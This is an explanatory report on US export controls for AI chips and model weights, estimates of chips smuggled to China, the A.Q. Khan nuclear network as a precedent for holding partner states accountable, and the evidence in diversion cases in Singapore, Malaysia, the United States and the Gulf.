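# Holding partner states accountable when their nationals divert AI chips or model weights

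## AI export controls and the Khan precedent

Export controls are government rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those chips out of China. Companies in many other countries may still buy the chips, so a firm in a friendly country can lawfully buy some and pass them on to a Chinese customer. This is diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country that its export terms do not allow. The friendly country is a partner state, meaning one that lawfully receives the technology and is on good terms with the government that controls it. For AI chips, that government is mainly the United States.

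When people in a partner state divert AI chips or let the weights of a powerful model leak, the United States has to decide whether to punish only the people and firms involved or their government as well. It faced the same choice over nuclear technology in 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's most celebrated nuclear scientist, admitted to selling the means of making bomb fuel. The United States eventually punished thirteen people and three companies. It did not punish Pakistan's government, and it made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally a few months after the confession. Whether it should handle AI cases the same way depends partly on what happened in the Khan case and on how AI export controls work.

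### Chips, weights and the reach of American rules

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them. Its chips include, from oldest to newest, the A100, the H100 and H200, and the faster B200 and B300 of the "Blackwell" generation. Buyers mostly purchase them in servers, which typically hold eight chips and cost several hundred thousand dollars. Because the generations differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents". *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, uses the usual method of dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The unit is rough because memory and software also affect performance.

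Training an AI model on these chips produces its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and the weights can't be recovered by shipping them back, as a stolen server can. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Nearly all known diversion cases involve chips.

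The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its reasons for controlling AI chips are military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of nuclear and other advanced weapons, and of surveillance systems. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added faster military decisions, electronic warfare and signals intelligence to these concerns. It also cited China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which deliberately blurs the line between commercial firms and military programmes, so a Chinese buyer's civilian status does little to reassure BIS. Many companies objected that unilateral controls would push foreign manufacturers to design products without American parts. China rejects BIS's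 reasoning, and Lu Pengyu, an embassy spokesperson, told Gerut in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) that Washington overstretches the idea of national security.

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence for sending chips above a performance threshold to China. BIS added Macau in January 2023 because chips could easily be moved from there to the mainland. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to several dozen more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. It would presume approval for most of the added countries, and refusal for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's note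 to clients, reports that in July 2026 destinations outside the listed groups could still generally receive advanced chips without a licence, subject to limits on who used them and for what.

Since then Washington has both loosened and tightened its controls. In April 2025 Commerce demanded licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the threshold, but it relented in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule allowed case-by-case licences for chips up to the H200's level of performance. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could let through up to a million chips, but far fewer have gone. In July 2026 BIS (2026) moved the UAE into a favoured group of export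 destinations, though chips bound for the Emirates still need a licence unless every recipient there appears on an approved list. Four months later BIS imposed licence requirements on shipments to five other partners (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil), as WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports.

American export controls apply abroad because BIS ties its authority to the item, wherever the seller is. The rules cover goods made in the United States, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or machinery. This last provision matters most for AI, because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips. If an assembler in Taiwan ships a server to a data centre in Malaysia, and the data centre's owner sells it on to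 a buyer in Shenzhen, both shipments are re-exports, meaning shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Each needs any licence required for its destination, even though the server never enters the United States. Until November 2026 the first shipment usually needed no licence, while the second needed one that BIS would normally have refused.

A reseller in Kuala Lumpur can break American law without dealing with an American. The United States can prosecute people who come within reach of its courts, and it can cut a company off from American goods. But it needs the Malaysian authorities to search a warehouse or seize a server in Malaysia.

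### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report what they ship, so every total is inferred from known cases, market gossip or customs records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drew on the first two. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud-computing businesses as fronts, order in bulk from server makers and ship part of the order onward. CNAS ran the model many times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range (Monte Carlo simulation). At the median, smuggled chips would have made up a tenth of the computing power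 for training that China acquired that year, though the range ran from 1 to 40 percent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, extended the count through the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts down for allegations that may prove false and up for undetected smuggling. It gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market vendors that journalists have found in China by how much each is likely to sell, which gives a median of about 700,000.

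The overlap between the market-side and supply-side estimates gives them some support, but less than it seems to, because both rely on the same few news investigations. The market-side estimate takes its main ranges from CNAS, as does an intermediate estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk. The supply-side estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI puts this share at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but says it could be as low as a tenth.

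Epoch AI's estimate also depends heavily on two cases, which supply nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in its table of diversion allegations. One is an indictment over servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, whose co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors allege sales of $2.5 billion to a front company but state outright only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If all of Megaspeed's chips are where they should be, the table falls to some 170,000 H100-equivalents and the scaled-up total shrinks accordingly.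 Epoch AI allowed for that possibility in its simulation.

Customs records can be used to check for diversion without relying on reporters or prosecutors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz treats the gap as consistent with smuggling. That claim is appropriately cautious, because two countries' trade figures seldom match and the same customs heading also covers ordinary servers.

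The newest estimate, of 4 December 2026, is also among the highest. In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts this at as many as 1.5 million chips. Part of the evidence is public customs data. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as going to China, because Chinese customs record where a product was made and Taiwanese customs record where it goes first. Nanos and colleagues used price to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. On this basis they count at least $11 billion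 of AI hardware in 2026. The price argument is good, but the 1.5-gigawatt total rests on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, and outsiders cannot check it in the same way.

At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, counted only shipments whose paperwork named a restricted Nvidia chip. It found 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and presents this count as a minimum. Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, but the customs figures make this hard to believe. A reasonable estimate is that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025 and a good deal more since, with Southeast Asia as a main route.

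These totals exclude chips that stay in Malaysia or Singapore while Chinese companies rent them over the internet, a practice that was generally legal before November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. By comparison, Grunewald counts only about 40,000 H200s that had legally entered mainland China under the new licences, fewer than Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find at a single Singaporean company.

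### The Khan network

Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Urenco did this with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate a lighter isotope from a heavier one. The process can make fuel for power stations or, at higher enrichment, material for bombs. Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and ran the state laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories, that enriched uranium for the country's weapons. To equip the laboratory, he built a network of foreign suppliers who knew how to get controlled parts past export officials. In the late 1980s, the network began selling to other buyers.

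The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) describes Khan's network as "one stop shopping" for countries that wanted nuclear weapons. Iran and Libya bought centrifuge designs, parts and, in some cases, whole centrifuges. Libya also got designs for a nuclear weapon. The department believed that North Korea had received centrifuge designs and equipment, and Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network was exposed, later acknowledged that about two dozen centrifuges had gone there. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it dealt with the network from 1987 to 1999. The network also gave Iran instructions for casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a warhead.

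Khan's suppliers lived in many countries, most of them on good terms with the United States. The United States later sanctioned thirteen people and three companies. The people were Pakistani, Turkish, British, German, Swiss, Malaysian and, in the case of the chief middleman, Sri Lankan. The companies were two Turkish electronics firms and a South African engineering business. Few of these people worked for a government. They ran workshops and trading offices, and much of what they handled looked like ordinary industrial equipment.

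The middleman was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a businessman based in Dubai. In 2001 Tahir arranged for a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, to make centrifuge components at a plant near Kuala Lumpur. The company shipped them to Dubai, where the paperwork listed a trading firm as the buyer, before they went on towards Libya. In a speech on 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush called another Dubai business, Tahir's computer company, a front for the network. Scomi said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted that it had not known their purpose. The arrangement ended in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found Malaysian centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and disclosed what it knew about its supplier.

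### Pakistan: a pardon, an alliance and late sanctions

On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on Pakistani television, confessed, and said that no one in the government had authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan was placed under house arrest in Islamabad, and American investigators could not question him directly. Six weeks after the pardon Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, announced in Islamabad that the United States would name Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that eases access to American military equipment. Bush signed the designation in June. Washington's priority was getting Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

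The sanctions came on 12 January 2009, almost five years after the confession and eight days before Bush left office. They drew on two statutes and two executive orders. One statute barred the US government from buying from the people on its list, and the other denied them support from the American export credit bank. One order added a ban on imports from them and on American aid to them. The other froze any assets they had under American jurisdiction, but it applied to only ten of the thirteen individuals, including Khan and his colleague Muhammad Farooq. The State Department (2009) told its embassy in Islamabad that the freeze did not cover a third Pakistani. It also instructed diplomats to warn the Pakistani government a few hours ahead and to stress that no government was under sanction.

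A leaked State Department cable, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), shows how Washington planned to defend leaving countries off the sanctions list. The cable sent press guidance to every American embassy. If asked why no country was listed, diplomats were to say that the laws in use did not target countries, and that eight governments, including Pakistan's, had worked closely with the United States to shut the network down. If asked whether Pakistan's government had taken part or known, they were to say that Pakistan had "assured us it had nothing to do with the network" and that the department had no information to refute this.

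Both answers are weak. The first explains why these particular laws could not be used against Pakistan, but not why Washington used no others. The second relies on the word of the Pakistani government, which at the time would not let American officials talk to Khan, the main witness. (The guidance was that the United States did not need direct access to him.) By then Khan had retracted his confession and said it was forced. Many outside analysts found it hard to believe that a guarded state laboratory could send whole centrifuges abroad without anyone in the army noticing. But press guidance is written to protect a policy, so this cable does not settle what American intelligence agencies privately thought.

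Khan Research Laboratories itself was not on the 2009 sanctions list, and embassies were to decline to comment on why. In March 2003 the United States had imposed two years of sanctions on the laboratory over missile dealings with North Korea. Washington could therefore penalise a Pakistani state body when it wanted to, but in 2009 it chose to penalise individuals instead.

The State Department also expected journalists to call the sanctions toothless, and it prepared the reply that they exposed the people involved and would deter others. It attributed the four-year delay to the complexity of the case and a wish to act against the whole group at once. By then, many of the people on the list had faced trial or detention elsewhere. Pleming (2009) reported in *US sanctions 13 tied to Pakistan's AQ Khan* that Khan was still under house arrest, but less than a month later a Pakistani court declared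 him a free citizen. The effects on others could be temporary too. The notice reproduced in the State Department's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019) ended the measures on Tahir under the two statutes after almost eleven years.

Pakistan passed an export control law covering nuclear and biological goods in September 2004, and American officials praised its later steps. The case for sparing Pakistan rests on this cooperation and on the sales having stopped. The US State Department said in 2009 that it believed the network was no longer operating.

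### The Emirates and Malaysia

Private companies in the UAE and Malaysia made or moved the goods for Khan's network, under export laws too weak to stop them, but neither government employed Khan. The 2009 sanctions were light on both countries. No company registered in the UAE was on the list, and the guidance for embassies explaining this was that the State Department had not sanctioned firms that no longer operated. The list included two businessmen from Malaysia, one of whom, Shah Hakim Zain, was chief executive of the group that owned the centrifuge-parts factory. Neither man faced the asset freeze, and the factory was not listed. Malaysia had arrested Tahir in May 2004 and held him without trial for four years. The State Department thanked both governments by name.

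The UAE came under pressure as a state from another part of the American government, mostly for another reason. Dubai was the main trading port for Iran, and American officials had worried for years about military and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) passing through it. In February 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a category of countries called "Destinations of Diversion Concern", to which exporters would need licences for more goods. The notice named no countries, but the factors BIS would weigh, as set out by Export Law Blog, a site run by an American trade lawyer, fit Dubai fairly well: a large volume of goods in transit, inadequate export controls, a proven inability to stop diversion, and a government unable or unwilling to cooperate in stopping shipments. Another factor was that the government was *not* itself involved in the diversion, as BIS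 had designed the category for states that were lax. The Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry understood that the proposal could apply to Dubai and submitted four pages of comments, which are in BIS's *Record of Comments* (2007).

The threat seems to have worked within weeks. In March 2007 the UAE's economy minister held talks in Washington and the UAE cabinet approved a draft export control law. A senior Commerce official then told colleagues that the UAE would not be on the list, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Burns (2007). The UAE enacted the law in August, and BIS never adopted the proposal.

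The threat probably turned a slow committee project into a statute, and American training shaped what the statute could do. The US Embassy Abu Dhabi's cable *Successful US - UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (2007) records that one of the law's drafters told American officials in autumn 2007 that work had begun about three years earlier, around the time of Khan's exposure. The drafter attributed the law partly to a 2004 United Nations resolution (Resolution 1540) that obliged every state to have export controls, and partly to workshops that the United States had paid for. The cable also shows how much help the UAE needed. The UAE had modelled its rules on strategic goods on Singapore's, including an outdated control list, and the American team handed over the European Union's list and urged a revision. Emirati officials asked basic questions about how to run a licensing office, and were startled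 by how many licences the United States issued in a year. They also asked for advance notice of American shipments to and through the UAE, so they would know what to watch for.

The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, from December 2010, found that three years after the law passed, the UAE had still not issued implementing regulations or fully staffed the office to oversee it. Individual emirates continued to enforce controls in the meantime. The UAE's ambassador listed six interceptions of Iran-bound cargo in the few months after June 2008 and said that the authorities had closed dozens of companies. By then the UAE also had a reason to enforce controls, because it was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States. The two countries signed an agreement on 15 January 2009, three days after the Khan sanctions.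 Some members of Congress wanted the president to certify better export controls before the agreement took effect, but their bill failed, and the agreement came into force that December.

Oddly, the United States treated the UAE, whose traders had moved parts for a Pakistani official, more harshly than it treated Pakistan. The UAE faced the prospect of tighter licensing for the whole country, while Pakistan gained an alliance with the United States. Concerns about Iran explain much of the UAE's treatment, and the war in Afghanistan explains much of Pakistan's, so the two outcomes are poor evidence of any American doctrine about how far a state answers for its nationals.

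Malaysia took longest to act. It had no general law on strategic exports when the *BBC China* was seized, and it did not pass one until 2010. The Strategic Trade Act requires permits for exporting, transshipping or brokering listed goods, and it also covers unlisted goods that an exporter has reason to suspect are heading for a forbidden use. The US role is less clear than in the Emirati case. American officials had encouraged such a law for years, and Iran had also used a network in Malaysia to buy dual-use goods, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but no public threat like the one of February 2007 preceded the law. The lower house passed the bill in April 2010, about a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak met President Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington. Obama welcomed the bill, and the timing suggests that Najib wanted something to bring to the meeting.

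In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry put the Act to a use unforeseen in 2010, invoking its clause on unlisted goods to require permits for the export or transit of American AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the ministry acted under pressure from Washington. The shipment it describes was travelling from one Asian country to another, with papers that described the servers as electric components.

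## Tracing diverted chips through Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Before Washington can penalise a reseller or press a partner government, it has to show that particular chips left the buyer who had promised to keep them and went to a prohibited destination. A criminal conviction also requires proof that somebody intended the diversion. Evidence that proves both points often has no bearing on whether officials in the transit country knew.

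Since early 2025 prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have brought several large cases over Nvidia chips, and Malaysian customs officers have seized servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Most of the public information is still allegation, although a Texan businessman and a Taiwanese contractor have pleaded guilty. Press reports include claims that are not in the charges, mainly about who the buyers were.

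### The Singapore fraud case

The Singaporean case began with an anonymous tip that someone was sending servers to Malaysia that might contain Nvidia chips. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records, according to Mothership (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were the chief executive and the head of sales of Aperia International, a Singaporean company that bought servers. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who police say controlled the firm Luxuriate Your Life. In court on 13 March, the prosecution said the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

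The charge is fraud by false representation, and the alleged victims are the companies that sold the servers. Sellers ask who the end user, the party running the machines, will be because the legality of a sale under American rules can depend on the answer. Police allege that the Aperia executives dishonestly named their own companies. The fraud charge lets Singapore prosecute the alleged deception under its own penal code without enforcing an American export rule or following a server to China. But convictions on every count would still leave open where the servers ended up. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), when K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, discussed the case in March 2025, Singapore knew of exports to Malaysia but not of any final destination beyond it.

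In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive the server maker Dell. The alleged conspiracy ran from November 2023 to February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), from July, added two more suppliers to the case, Supermicro and Asus. It also announced the first charges against companies, which were three in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life. Li's fraud charges concern a different assurance, given to Supermicro in November 2023, that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. The charges also include money laundering. Police accuse Wei of putting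 about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house, and they have blocked its sale.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a buyer further down the supply chain, Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of one Singaporean firm, Superphi, and chief operating officer of another, NJ Global Financial. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that police allege the two firms obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces one charge per transaction for acquiring the benefits of crime, on the ground that Shi had reason to believe Aperia had obtained the servers by fraud. Including Shi and the two firms, five people and six companies have now been charged.

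Nanos and colleagues found prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per AI server. At those prices, the 917 servers would be worth about $320 million to $410 million, a range that includes the prosecution's $390 million. The server count and the $390 million may therefore refer to much the same goods, though prosecutors announced them twenty months apart and in charges against different people.

These are all still allegations. Wei has pleaded not guilty to 11 charges and the Aperia group denies wrongdoing, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. A wiki is a weak source for a plea, but its count of charges matches the police's eight for fraud and three for money laundering.

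### Supermicro and OBON

The largest American case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors charged each with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act (the statute behind BIS's rules), smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. They have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three.

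The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged route to China through Southeast Asia. A Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call "Company-1", ordered servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors trace $510 million worth to China, all sent between late April and mid-May 2025.

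On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea makes the existence of an illegal scheme much harder to dispute, but it doesn't settle the role of Liaw, who continued to deny taking part (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and has since pleaded not guilty. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, and Sun may testify for the prosecution (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

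Prosecutors have not publicly identified Company-1. A Bloomberg investigation, published in Malaysia by The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, named it as OBON Corp. of Bangkok, citing unnamed people familiar with the case. The same people said the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON or Supermicro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. The reporters could not reach OBON, and a Thai government spokesperson declined to comment.

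Sun has admitted to a conspiracy, but the accusations against Liaw and Chang still await trial, and the alleged roles of OBON and Alibaba rest on press reports that cite anonymous sources. A government that wanted to act against Thailand over the case would need stronger evidence or would have to release what it has.

### Chips bought inside the United States

Some smugglers bought their chips in the United States and shipped them out through Southeast Asia. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, who all lived in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Ho and Li owned a Tampa company that claimed to be a real estate agency but never handled a property deal and served as a front for buying Nvidia chips. Raymond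 allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics business in Alabama.

Prosecutors allege four shipments to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two were completed between October 2024 and January 2025 and carried 400 A100s, an older chip than those in the Supermicro case. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. All four defendants are charged with violating export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Gerut still described the claims as allegations in May 2026.

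In a larger scheme, which the Justice Department made public in December 2025 as "Operation Gatekeeper", Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. At the time of the December announcement, two others had been accused but not convicted: Benlin Yuan of conspiring to break export controls, and Fanyue Gong of conspiring to smuggle.

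The Gatekeeper case is a reason for caution about blaming partner states. According to the complaint against Gong, buyers told sellers that the chips were for American customers, or for customers in countries to which chips could be exported without a licence, but the chips went to warehouses in the United States, where workers relabelled them for export to mainland China and Hong Kong. A partner state can therefore appear in the paperwork of a diversion even if no chips passed through it, and its customs service would have had nothing to find.

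### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian authorities have seized a shipment of AI servers but have announced no charges. On 15 October 2026, customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in a Malaysian airport's free trade zone, where goods can change planes without formally entering the country. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives their value as 49.5 million ringgit, or about $12 million. The shipment lacked the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025. Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, linked it to a syndicate behind at least five smuggling attempts involving more than 100 million ringgit of chips.

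One of these attempts was a shipment of 72 servers in June, worth 52.9 million ringgit according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The June and October shipments together total 102 million ringgit, so either the other cases were small or the official total is imprecise. The October servers were worth roughly $400,000 each, the price of a full AI server. The June servers were worth less than half that and were probably older or smaller.

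Customs officers have called in a Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment to help with the investigation. Aspalila would not name the country the servers came from or the one they were going to. Officials have not confirmed that the destination was China, though it is the obvious guess given the demand there. They also have not said whether the servers ever had a declared end user in Malaysia. If the servers were only in transit through Malaysia, the original sale took place elsewhere, and the search for a false declaration has to start in the country they came from.

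These seizures show that Malaysian officers can find servers and are willing to stop them, but the two shipments were worth about $25 million, compared with the $11 billion or more that Nanos and colleagues count for 2026. Malaysia is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported chips it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

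### The Gulf

The evidence about the Gulf is much thinner. Prosecutors did not name a Gulf state as a stop on the route in any of the cases described above. The Exchange Asia's *Three Men Facing Nvidia Chip Fraud Charges Receive Additional Charges* reports that in early 2025 American authorities were investigating whether DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted chips through third parties in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. A press report of an inquiry into a Chinese buyer, with the UAE as one of several possible routes, is much weaker evidence than a charge against an Emirati firm would be.

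Beyond that, there is mostly concern rather than evidence. David Rybicki, an American lawyer who works on export investigations, told Gerut that the UAE is a typical stop for controlled goods on their way to Russia or China, and that he expected BIS to station agents there. He was speaking of controlled technology in general, which includes cheap components for Russian weapons, and gave no example involving AI chips. BIS is also concerned enough to require a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE.

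That requirement may partly explain the lack of cases. Until November 2026, buyers in Thailand and Malaysia generally faced no similar requirement, so a smuggler would have had good reason to choose Southeast Asia. Some cases may also exist but not have surfaced, since most export investigations take years, as Rybicki pointed out. Dubai's part in the Khan network and in trade with Iran is a good reason to look closely at the Emirates, but it doesn't show that AI chips have been diverted through them.

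### What each kind of evidence can prove

A case usually starts with sales records, which show who ordered the servers, who paid and what the buyer told the seller. These records may be enough on their own in the Singapore case, because if Aperia International sold 917 servers to other firms, it was not the end user, wherever the servers went next. Bank records can link a sale to a Chinese customer. The defendants in Florida allegedly received $3.89 million from China, and Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million. But payments only show who wanted the chips, not whether they arrived. Buyers in China may well have paid for some of the chips that American agents seized.

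Invoices are also an unreliable guide to where chips end up. Singapore once accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's quarterly billings, second only to the United States, which helped to bring it under suspicion (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Singapore's trade ministry replied that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Multinational companies have their Singaporean offices pay for equipment that is shipped directly to another country. The gap between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure smuggling, although smugglers can hide their purchases among such sales.

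Customs data can show that goods moved and sometimes help identify a firm. Bloomberg compared OBON's recorded imports of AI servers with the dates in the Supermicro indictment. The imports fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1 for an audit, and climbed in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say large numbers of servers were going to China. The match supports what the anonymous sources said, but the spring increase is weaker evidence because the United States was then about to require permits for AI chips going to Thailand, under a rule it later dropped. An honest Thai buyer would also have hurried to import them.

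Import records are also limited because they cover only arrivals. A server that leaves under a false description is either missing from the export figures or listed in them as something else. Comparing two countries' totals, as Juniewicz did for Malaysia and China, can reveal that goods are leaking somewhere, but it can't identify the company responsible.

Inspectors can visit a buyer to look for the servers, but several inspections in the Supermicro case had discouraging results. Company-1's purchases grew so fast that Supermicro audited it in October 2024 and paused shipments. Supermicro's compliance staff imposed another short pause in April 2025 and ordered a further review that August. According to the indictment, the defendants prepared for the review by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, and Company-1 paid for entertainment for one of the auditors. A few days later,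 BIS asked Supermicro to stop all shipments to Company-1. When a Commerce Department officer came to see the servers, Sun allegedly helped set up dummy servers again and lied about them.

An end-use check of this kind proves only that objects resembling servers were in a warehouse on a certain day. Inspectors could learn more by switching the machines on and by choosing which ones to test without telling the owner in advance. Even then, someone could move a genuine server the following week. A failed check is much better evidence than a passed one, because if the owner can't produce the servers, or produces fakes, the authorities know that something is wrong even before they learn where the real ones are. In this case, surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, and the attempt to deceive the inspector became part of the evidence.

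Serial numbers come closest to linking a particular machine to a particular sale, because the maker can use the number to identify the server's first buyer. This works well when investigators have the machine. Malaysian customs officers, for example, could use the numbers on the servers they seized to find out which company's promise was broken. It works less well when the machine is in a Chinese data centre that no American official can enter. A number printed on a label is also weaker evidence than one read from the electronics, because labels come off, and prosecutors allege that the defendants in both the Supermicro and Gatekeeper cases changed them. Even with a reliable number, investigators still have to reconstruct every later sale, because the first buyer may have sold the server honestly to someone who then diverted it.

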